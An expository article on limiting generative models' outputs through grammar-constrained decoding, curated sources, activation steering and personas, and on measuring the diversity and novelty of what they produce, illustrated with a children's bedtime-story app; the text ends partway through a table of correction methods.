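# Constraining generative models while keeping their outputs varied and new

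## What it means to bound a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. People who build products on generative models seldom want everything a model can produce. A bank needs answers in a format that its other software can read, and a publisher of children's stories needs to keep out anything frightening. Such limits shrink the range of possible outputs, which is the source of a model's variety. Part of the appeal of a story generator is that the same request can produce different stories.

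Two terms separate what a limit might cost. Diversity is how much a set of outputs to the same request differ from one another. Novelty is how far an output differs from a stated reference set, such as the stories people have already written. (Putting numbers on either takes some care, which is the next section's business.)

### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all",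 "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The software still has to pick a token. It could always take the most probable one, but then the same prompt always gives the same text, and Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as generic and often repetitive. The usual method is sampling, a random draw in which "all" comes up 44 percent of the time. The software adds the drawn token to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the draw lands on a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole story is therefore a product:

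P(story | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software divides every logit by the temperature and then applies softmax. In the toy case this gives:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
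| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

(The zeros are very small numbers after rounding.)

Over a middle range, temperature controls how varied a model's outputs are. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports that raising the temperature of a small Llama model from 0.25 to 1.0 made its proposed molecules more diverse with no loss of validity. Beyond that range, the model broke the chemical constraint in its task more often.

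A similar limit appears in stories. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) ran 500 creative prompts through another small Llama model at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. Two larger models judged the responses. One ranked the response at 1.5 last on 499 prompts, and the other did so on all 500. The judges had instructions to penalise incoherence, so the result was partly predetermined, but three of the paper's authors, ranking 150 of the prompts without seeing the temperatures, agreed almost every time. The rankings of 0.3 and 0.8 were close. At 1.5, the number of tokens needed to cover 95 percent of the probability rose from about 1 to about 131. High temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, whether apt or absurd, so it is a poor remedy for a model that has too few good ideas among its most likely options.

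### Base models and post-training

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a request for a bedtime story, it may well produce a second request, as if continuing a web page of writing exercises. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through some mix of supervised fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses, preference training on pairs of responses with the better one labeled, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some check.

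Most companies don't release the intermediate versions of their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models at every stage of training, along with the data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. Several assistants were built from it. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions were trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can use these releases to look for the stage at which outputs start to resemble one another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), discussed in a later section, does this with 13 of the smaller Olmo 3 models.

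Post-training already limits a model before an app developer adds any rules, because it shifts probability towards the kinds of answers that trainers preferred. If the assistant then writes dull stories under the developer's rules, the cause may be post-training rather than those rules.

### Hard and soft constraints

Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, define a constraint as a testable statement about the output and a condition as a testable statement about the input. This is narrower than ordinary usage, in which almost any instruction counts as a constraint. If a six-year-old requests a story with no sentence longer than twelve words, the child's age is a condition and the sentence limit is a constraint, because anyone can check it against the finished story. Such a test accepts some texts and rejects the rest, so a constraint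 amounts to a set of allowed outputs, which is also how *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines hard constraints.

Software enforces a hard constraint, so a forbidden output cannot appear. Usually, the software checks each candidate token during generation and blocks it if the text so far, plus that token, could not grow into an allowed output. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a system for constraining computer code, illustrates this check with the task of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. After "1+2", the software blocks a plus sign, because that would fix the even number 2 as one of the terms. It allows another digit 2, because "1+22" can still become "1+221". This method guarantees that any text it returns satisfies the constraint, but not that the text is good or that generation finishes within a given time.

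A soft constraint makes forbidden outputs less likely without ruling them out. Many limits are soft because softmax raises *e* to the power of each token's score, and the result is greater than zero for any finite score. An intervention that only changes the scores by finite amounts can therefore make a token very unlikely but not impossible. Even a small probability may be too high at scale. If one story in 100,000 contains something a child should not read, an app that serves a million stories a month will serve about ten such stories.

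Whether a rule is hard or soft depends on how it is enforced, not how it is worded. An instruction to answer in JSON (a standard notation for labelled fields) is exact, but it is only a soft format request if nothing enforces it beyond the prompt, and it becomes hard when the system enforces it token by token.

### One story generator, four limits

Suppose an app writes bedtime stories for children aged five to eight. A child picks a hero, and the app shows a story on three illustrated pages. The app's makers want the stories to fit the screen, get facts about animals right, stay gentle, and sound like the app's narrator, an elderly tortoise. Each of these goals suggests a different technique.

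To fit the screen, they can use grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a formal grammar. The grammar might require a title and three pages, with only words from an approved list on each page. The blocking happens after the model computes its probabilities and before a token is drawn. If the toy vocabulary above allowed only "all" and "your", those tokens would hold 0.59 of the model's probability, and after rescaling they would have about 0.75 and 0.25. This hard constraint can guarantee form but does little to control meaning. Nagy and colleagues point out that the grammars in common use cannot express many properties of a program's meaning, such as whether it adds a number to a piece of text by mistake. Their system goes further only because programming languages have exact rules for such things. No exact rule defines "frightening", so the grammar could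 still allow a story in which the fox eats the rabbit, as long as it used only approved words.

For the facts, the makers can use a curated source, a set of documents they choose in advance. The app might look up a passage on hedgehogs in a children's encyclopedia and add it to the prompt, or the makers might change the model itself by training it on approved books. The makers can guarantee which documents they supplied, but the story may still contradict the passage or mix it with something from pretraining.

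Training a generative model only on a narrow source limits the material it can recombine. *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models* (Chutaux, 2026) treats a training corpus as a bounded world and describes two image generators. One learned only from pictures, and its output stayed close to them. The other also drew on literary texts from the same period and produced more varied forms. Because the generators also differed in design, the comparison cannot show that the texts caused the greater variety.

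Activation steering might be a way to keep stories gentle. A language model computes its scores through many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that is associated with a trait, such as menace, and subtract a vector along that direction before the model finishes computing its scores. Steering only shifts probabilities, so it can't guarantee that any single story will be gentle, but it can influence traits that no grammar could specify.

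The tortoise is an example of persona conditioning, in which a model answers as a described character. The simplest method is to describe the character in the system prompt, text that the software adds before the user's message without showing it to the user. Jurafsky and Martin note that such prompts can be long (one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has 1,700 words) and that they set a role and a tone along with rules. A persona acts only through the text that the model reads. It is the easiest of the four techniques to set up, and it is as soft a constraint as steering. A child who types "stop being a tortoise" may get a different narrator.

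A real app would probably combine several of these. Only the grammar puts a hard constraint on the output, and it covers the property parents care about least.

### How large a small space can be

It is tempting to think that a strict template must lead to monotony. Take a single sentence with six gaps:

*One [time], a [adjective] [animal] found a [object] in the [place] and gave it to a [friend].*

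With 20 approved words for each of its six gaps, the template allows 20⁶, or 64 million, sentences. Two such sentences in a row allow about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations. A child who hears one story a night from their fifth birthday to their tenth hears about 1,800 stories, so they will never exhaust the template. Free text allows far more strings, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, but nearly all of those are gibberish.

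The number of allowed sentences is still a weak guide to diversity. All 64 million share one plot, and the variety a reader sees also depends on how the model spreads its probability over them. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 in each of the six gaps, then 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, of the sentences it produces will be identical.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) offers a way to classify the novelty of variety within a template, which may seem limited. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and describes three ways it happens.

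Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The combination must have a point as well as being new, since shaking marbles in a bag also produces new arrangements, but ones that nobody values.

Exploratory creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as a verse form, a school of painting or a theory in chemistry. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, compares the rules of such a space to English syntax, in that anything that follows them fits the style. Spaces differ greatly in size. People have already made every possible move in noughts-and-crosses. Chess has a finite but astronomically large number of moves, and Boden thinks nobody will ever exhaust the sonnet.

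Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space, making previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Kekulé gave up that assumption and opened a whole branch of chemistry.

In Boden's terms, a fixed boundary permits combination and exploration but excludes any transformation of the rules it enforces. The story app's grammar allows endless three-page stories, but never a four-page story or one told as a map. It still allows other transformations, such as a story told backwards, which breaks a deep convention of bedtime stories but fits on three pages. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which turns Boden's three kinds into reasoning procedures for language models, similarly lets its transforming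 step change a task's mutable rules but not its immutable ones. Someone has to decide which rules are immutable. In the app, the three-page limit comes from the screen, while the rule that the hero always gets home may be only a habit.

Excluding transformation means losing the chance of a revolution in form, but that seems a small loss for a children's app, or for most products. Boden holds that the great majority of what professional artists and scientists do, Mozart included, is exploration. Boden also concedes that the line between exploration and transformation is blurred, since even a trivial change of rule allows things that were impossible before. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) notes that transformation is regarded as the highest form of creativity because of its part in breakthroughs such as non-Euclidean geometry.

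Losses are more worrying when they affect the kinds of novelty that a boundary is supposed to leave intact. Combining ideas requires a rich stock of them, which an approved word list or a narrow source reduces. If "dentist" is not on the list, for example, the model cannot write about a dragon visiting one. Steering and personas don't remove any ideas, but they can make improbable stories even rarer, and unusual combinations are improbable almost by definition.

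### The question

A constraint that shrinks the set of possible outputs may remove wanted variety along with the unwanted outputs. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of computer programs: those a model is likely to write, those people want, and those the constraint allows. A constraint is unsound if it allows programs that nobody wants, and incomplete if it rejects programs that people do want. The story app's word list is both unsound and incomplete, since it allows the fox's dinner, which is unwanted, and rejects the dragon's dentist, which is wanted.

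A constraint that omits a small part of a language's rules can do disproportionate damage. The constraint that Biagiola and colleagues tested on the programming language TypeScript could not handle calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. In one case, a model was about to call a function it had not yet defined, "isPalindrome". The software blocked that name, so the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function with an unrelated purpose. The resulting program was valid but gave wrong answers.

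*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a constraint allows the correct answer, and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same, then blocking other tokens cannot make that answer less likely, because the blocked tokens' probability goes to the tokens that remain. The proof is sound, but it concerns tasks with one right answer, where the constraint only has to keep that answer available. A story generator has millions of right answers, and its users want many of them. A constraint can reduce variety by excluding good stories and by changing the relative probabilities of the stories it still allows. The theory of constrained decoding describes the second effect exactly.

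## How diversity and novelty are measured

Suppose the story app writes four stories from the same request, and a tester wants one number for how much they differ. That number depends on what the tester counts as a difference. Two stories can share a plot but hardly any words, or share most of their words but have opposite endings, so a constraint can appear to reduce diversity on one measure but not on another.

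### Words, meanings and ideas

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. "The fox slept" and "The fox woke" contain four two-word runs, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75.

Long texts score lower because words recur. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, use a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. It divides the number of different tokens, N, by the number that random draws would produce:

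EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 1,000, random draws produce about 95 different tokens in a text of 100 and about 632 in a text of 1,000. Plain distinct-1 would fall from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the same process produced both texts, while EAD would be 1 for both. Neither version detects that "the fox slept" and "the vixen dozed" mean nearly the same thing.

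An embedding model turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

The mean distance between outputs levels off as variety grows. If a large sample divides evenly among two, four or eight completely different kinds of story, the mean distance is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure that would instead be 2, 4 or 8. The measure is based on the "effective number" of species in ecology, which accounts for how evenly a population is spread among them.

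To compute the Vendi score of n outputs, the software fills a table with the similarity of every pair, divides each entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) The eigenvalues, written λ, are never negative and sum to one, so they can stand in for probabilities in the formula for entropy:

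Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Take four stories that form two identical pairs, with similarity 1 within a pair and 0 between pairs. The normalised matrix is:

```
1/4  1/4   0    0
1/4  1/4   0    0
 0    0   1/4  1/4
 0    0   1/4  1/4
```

Multiplying the matrix by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 1/2. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of 1/2, and the remaining two are zero. The entropy of the eigenvalues is ln 2 and the score is 2, which matches the number of different stories in the set.

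In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) group answers by meaning and count the groups. They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so retelling a story with new character names doesn't count as a different answer. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the other 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79 percent of the time (an appendix gives 71 percent), so small differences between models on this benchmark mean little.

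The large differences are harder to dismiss. Among 20 models, most of them released in 2024, the average number of clusters in ten answers ranged from 1.76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.74 for a one-billion-parameter Llama. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" and "Luna Mist", while the paper's authors suggested "Oolong", "Teazle" and "Greg".

The measures can rank the same small sets in different orders:

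| Four stories | Clusters | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pairs | 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Three identical, one completely different | 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Four different plots, every pair with similarity 0.8 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

A cluster count ignores how unevenly the stories fall into clusters. The Vendi score accounts for that, but it depends on accurate similarities between the stories. The last row is a realistic case. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, and found that 20 to 32 percent of the pairs had an embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers to the same prompt share a topic, which raises their embedding similarity.

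### Two tests from psychology

AI researchers have also borrowed creativity tests designed for people. The alternate uses task, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford in 1967, asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) describes three scoring traditions. The first measures properties of the answers themselves, such as the distance in meaning between the use and the object. The second measures how rare a use is among other people's answers, after grouping rephrasings of the same idea. In the third, human judges rate novelty or usefulness.

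The divergent association task, from 2021, is shorter. The test-taker names ten nouns that are as unrelated to one another as possible, and software scores the average distance in meaning between them. Closely related nouns, such as "cat", "dog" and "hamster", lower the score.

High scores on these tests are weak evidence of diversity in the sense used here, because each test can score one set of answers without comparing it with others. A model that gave every user the same ten unrelated nouns would score well every time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* that the number of ideas, a traditional part of the scoring, is less informative for a model that can list ideas easily. Tutone and colleagues point out that even for people, nobody has proved that this kind of test predicts creativity in general.

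### One model, many models and human work

A parent who reads an app's stories aloud every night will notice if one model's stories are repetitive. A publisher who receives a thousand submissions from writers using different chatbots has a problem if the models all produce the same plots. A model can also produce varied stories that aren't new, for instance by copying each one from a different published book.

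Measuring novelty requires a reference set. The Creativity Index, one of the measures that Tutone and colleagues tested, searches about 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for word-for-word matches. For each length L from 5 to 12, it calculates the share of a story's words that are not in any matching run of L or more words, then adds these shares together. This would detect a copied paragraph but miss a plot retold in different words.

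Human work can also be a baseline for diversity, since people repeat one another too. Azad and Baten use the ratio:

ρ = (1 − average similarity of model outputs) / (1 − average similarity of human outputs)

If pairs of stories by different people had an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs by one model averaged 0.8, ρ would be (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.5. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on stories, advertising slogans and alternate uses, so each model's outputs were less varied than those of a group of people doing the same task.

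Convergence across models is easy to overstate without a suitable baseline. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, reported that 25 models asked for a metaphor involving time produced two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found that the answers did concentrate, but around rivers alone. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, with a long tail of other images, including pickpockets and glaciers. The effective number of images was 6.23, but it fell to 1.86 when they excluded answers that offered several metaphors to choose from.

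Jiang and colleagues also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are almost certain to differ. Their same-prompt pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs in a stricter baseline, made up of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Some convergence therefore remains, but they collected no human answers, so it is unclear how much of it is specific to machines.

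### Shared meaning, different form

Most of this evidence comes from embeddings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) compared embedding similarity with 24 other measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.14 with the form ratings, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. Matching answers sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, at 0.61.

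The researchers then collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 open-ended questions. For every measure they computed:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

N is 1 when answers from two models are no further apart than two answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs from the whole collection. N was 0.91 for embeddings and 0.81 for sentence matching, but 0.34 for BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and about 0.1 for the stock phrases that open and close an answer. The models' answers therefore shared most of their meaning but differed much more in how they were expressed. If the same is true of bedtime stories, switching the app to another model would change their wording more than their plot.

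The choice of measure also affects whether diversity appears to rise or fall over time. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings and found that outputs became less diverse over three years of model releases. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10 percent from 2024 to 2026, but their sentence-level distance rose by 9.6 percent. Among the measures that changed significantly, most showed models becoming more different from each other (14 of 21) and individual models becoming more repetitive (17 of 22). The 15 models in this comparison were open-weight and varied in size, so the trend may differ for the largest commercial systems.

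Measures can also diverge within one family. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Olmo 3 assistants kept a varied vocabulary while their embedding diversity fell.

### Why errors look like diversity

All these measures count mistakes as diversity. Random tokens would score high on distinct-n, and a model that gets a sum wrong in ten ways scores as more diverse than one that gets it right ten times. Quality-filtered diversity counts only outputs that are correct or acceptable. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) define one version as the number of different acceptable outputs divided by the number of outputs generated. A model that writes ten stories with ten different plots scores 0.2 if eight are incoherent, while a model that writes nine coherent stories with four plots between them and one incoherent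 story scores 0.4.

One evaluation used 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program counted as acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if their results matched on all of those inputs. Base models tended to look more diverse than assistants on embedding distance, but the ranking reversed on quality-filtered diversity.

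One of their formulas for code counts a working program and a broken one as a differing pair. A set of two identical working programs and two broken ones therefore scores 0.67, while a set of four identical working programs scores zero. Their formula for stories adds nothing for such pairs, and the assistants also scored higher on it.

Among programs that worked, however, Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training repeated themselves more than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. The preference-trained models scored higher overall because more of their programs worked. Developers should choose between these measures based on their product. If a story app can easily discard bad outputs and try again, they should look at variety among the good ones, but if it shows users every output, they should look at how many different good stories it produces per attempt.

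Zhang and colleagues include quality in a score they call utility. Each new idea earns up to ten points, repeats earn nothing, and later answers count for less because the user may have stopped asking. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2 out of 10. The small Llama had the most clusters and scored 2.81, while GPT-4o scored 3.27 with fewer than half as many.

### Language models as judges of creativity

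Stories can't be tested by running them, as programs can, so researchers often use another language model to judge them. Tutone and colleagues compared such a judge with 115 people on 200 unlabeled stories, 100 by human writers and 100 by five recent models. On a five-point scale for creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge, Llama 3.3, gave averages of 4.90 and 5.00. It also gave every AI story the top score for originality, so it could not have detected a constraint that made those stories less original. On the human stories, its ratings for surprise had almost no correlation with people's (0.01). Each story had only about two human ratings, and noise in those ratings would lower any correlation, but it can't explain why the judge gave every AI story the top score for originality.

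Formula-based scores did no better. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. Lu and colleagues found that the index separated creative from uncreative writing well, but they had labelled all the human narratives creative and all the AI ones uncreative, so it may have been detecting whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

Judges may also prefer typical answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier work in which model judges gave higher scores than people did to text that was easy for the judges to predict. They then tested whether post-training strengthens this preference, using two families of seven-billion-parameter models as both writers and judges. Post-training made the stories more predictable. Measured with a model from the other family, surprise per token fell by 7 to 9 percent for one family's stories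 and 24 to 25 percent for the other's. The judges' preferences barely changed. The data are consistent with a shift of at most about 5 percentage points towards the more predictable story, even for pairs that differed widely. Judges from only one family slightly preferred predictable stories, both before and after post-training.

When asked which of two texts was "more creative", no post-trained judge reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. All the judges reliably preferred the story when asked which text was "better".

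Larger judges have a mixed record. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge matched human ratings of creativity in machine-learning engineering better than the other automatic measures did, and it showed no bias towards length. The judge in *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) performed somewhat worse than trained human raters on the alternate uses task. For marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reports rank correlations with human panels of typically 0.35 or lower, and changing the judge often changed which model ranked first. Using several judges helps only partly. Five judges in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.77 with one another, but they could agree because they share the same biases. Anyone who uses a model judge for stories should first check it against human ratings of the same kind of story.

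### What a fair test reports

Suppose the app's makers generate 100 stories with their grammar and 100 without it, using the same model, requests and temperature. The results might be (these numbers are invented):

| | Without grammar | With grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that fit the screen | 60 | 100 |
| Stories that fit and are acceptable | 50 | 70 |
| Different plots among those | 30 | 28 |

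The perfect fit and the 20 extra usable stories count in the grammar's favor, but plots per usable story fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Part of that fall would come from the size of the sets, since larger sets contain more repeats. Drawing 50 of the 70 stories at random before comparing plots would correct for this. A combined score, such as the one in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024), can help to rank systems, but by itself it would not show whether quality or variety had changed. A fair test needs separate scores for constraint satisfaction, quality and diversity, all from the same outputs, and an unconstrained control.

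## Theory: what enforcing a grammar does to a model's distribution

Better rules could stop the app's grammar from excluding good stories. But the way software enforces a grammar can change the relative probabilities of the stories that remain, even if the grammar excludes only stories nobody wants.

### Masking, step by step

A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings of text are valid. The standard way to enforce one is masking:

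1. Before generation, the software compiles the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as text comes in.
2. As the model writes, the automaton reads each token and changes state. Its state determines which tokens can still lead to a valid string.
3. The model computes its logits, and the software replaces that of each invalid token with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero.
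4. Softmax rescales the probabilities of the valid tokens so that they sum to one.
5. The software draws a token and returns to step 2. It stops when it draws the end token, which is valid only once the string is complete.

A finite-state automaton is enough for the story app's title and three pages. Formats that let brackets nest to any depth, such as JSON, need a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to track the open brackets.

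Tokens complicate the second step because they rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a language for logic formulas with the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". A model may write an operator as several tokens, so after "bv" the software has to keep track of all three possibilities. A single token can also span the end of one symbol and the start of the next.

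If the automaton is correct, every string that reaches the end token is valid, but only in form. A grammar can require a number after "A hedgehog's litter usually has", but it can't ensure that the number is right or that a joke is funny.

Where the rules are exact, programmers can extend the guarantee beyond grammar. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) presents a parser for a simplified version of the programming language Lua that also tracks which variables exist and their types. With some further restrictions, the scripts that a model writes for a video game always finish running without an error, though what they add to the game, such as a new magic power, can still be boring.

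### The ideal target

Suppose the app let the model write freely and threw away every story that broke the grammar. The surviving stories would keep their relative probabilities, so a story that was twice as likely as another would still be twice as likely. This is the ideal target:

P(s | valid) = P(s) / Z if the string s is valid, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of all valid strings, which is also the share of free outputs that are valid. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that, of all the distributions that always obey the constraint, this one is closest to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence:

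KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) × log₂(q(s) / p(s))

The divergence is zero when q and p are the same, and it grows as q favours strings that p makes unlikely.

Masking generally does not produce this target distribution. Özgü and colleagues show why with a model that writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so Z is 17/32 and the target gives each valid string probability 1/17.

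Under masking, the first bit is 0 half the time, since either bit can begin a valid string. After a 0, the software blocks every 1, so the string can only become 00000. Masking therefore gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the other valid strings at 1/32.

The target distribution has an entropy of log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits, and the masked distribution has an entropy of 3 bits. Raising 2 to the power of each entropy gives the effective number of strings, which is 17 for the target and 8 for the masked distribution. Masking therefore cuts the effective number by more than half, even though the model can still generate every valid string.

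Real models show the same effect. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a model that had to name the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave a probability of 57.44 percent to "matrix_rank", which that version no longer has, 19.21 percent to the correct "linalg.matrix_rank", and 0.20 percent to "matrix_power", which does something else. Masking let the model begin with "matrix", because some valid names do, and then blocked "rank". The most likely remaining continuation was "power", so the probability of "matrix_power" rose to 57.70 percent. Under the target distribution, the correct name would have stayed 96 times as likely as "matrix_power". The constraint was correct here, unlike the one that turned "isPalindrome" into "isNaN".

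In both examples, masking gives too much probability to openings that seldom lead to a valid string. This doesn't always reduce variety. Suppose a model starts 90 percent of its stories with a hedgehog and 10 percent with a dragon, and that every hedgehog story fits the grammar but only one dragon story in a hundred does. The target distribution is 99.9 percent hedgehog stories, while masking still produces 10 percent dragon stories. The masked stories look more varied, but the mask had to force most of the dragon stories to fit the grammar, which may have made them worse.

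### Looking ahead

To hit the target, the software needs to know how likely each opening is to end well. Expected future grammaticality, written c, is the probability that the model would produce a valid string if it continued freely from a given point. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, give the target's next-token probabilities as

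P(token | text so far, valid) ∝ P(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

In the five-bit example, c is 1 after a first bit of 1 and 1/16 after a first bit of 0, because the model must then draw four more zeros. Multiplying each by the model's probability of 1/2 gives weights of 16/32 and 1/32, which rescale to 16/17 and 1/17, so the string 00000 again has probability 1/17.

Masking treats c as 1 for every valid token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking matches the target only if c is the same for all the valid tokens at each step. A rule that every story must start with the word "Title" causes no distortion of this kind, because it leaves only one token to choose.

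Nie and colleagues also prove that computing c exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, even for a model that ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems that have no known efficient solution. Small formats are manageable because software can list every valid string. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance between masking and the target was 0.17 to 0.68 with the model Qwen3-8B, and using exact values of c eliminated this distance. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it is 0.44 in the five-bit example. A low-compute estimate that looked only one token ahead made the results worse for some JSON formats.

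### Feasible mass

Feasible mass is the share of the model's next-token probability that falls on valid tokens. It was 0.59 in the earlier toy example, where the grammar allowed only "all" and "your". *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* shows that the KL divergence between a masked step and the model's own step is

log₂(1 / feasible mass)

A step with a feasible mass of 0.59 adds 0.76 bits of divergence, and a step with a feasible mass of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. Summing these over the steps of each output and averaging over outputs gives the divergence for whole texts, which the paper calls a projection tax.

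The tax overstates the damage, because even the ideal target differs from the free model. Its divergence is log₂(1/Z), the minimum for any method that obeys the constraint. In the five-bit example, that minimum is 0.91 bits. Masking diverges by 2 bits on average, because it writes 00000 half the time and each of that string's last four zeros adds one bit, while strings that start with 1 add nothing. Only the difference, 1.09 bits, is avoidable.

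Low feasible mass distorts relative probabilities only when it varies between valid strings, because masking divides each string's probability by the product of the feasible masses at each step. For example, a model that often opens with conversational text may give an opening brace a probability of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits of surprisal. Every valid JSON answer has that brace, so masking at that step leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

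### Correcting by trial and error

Researchers have proposed many corrections, all of which can keep the guarantee of valid form:

| Method | Relation to the ideal target | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 1/Z attempts per output, on average |
| ASAp | Exact in the limit | A fresh start after each error |
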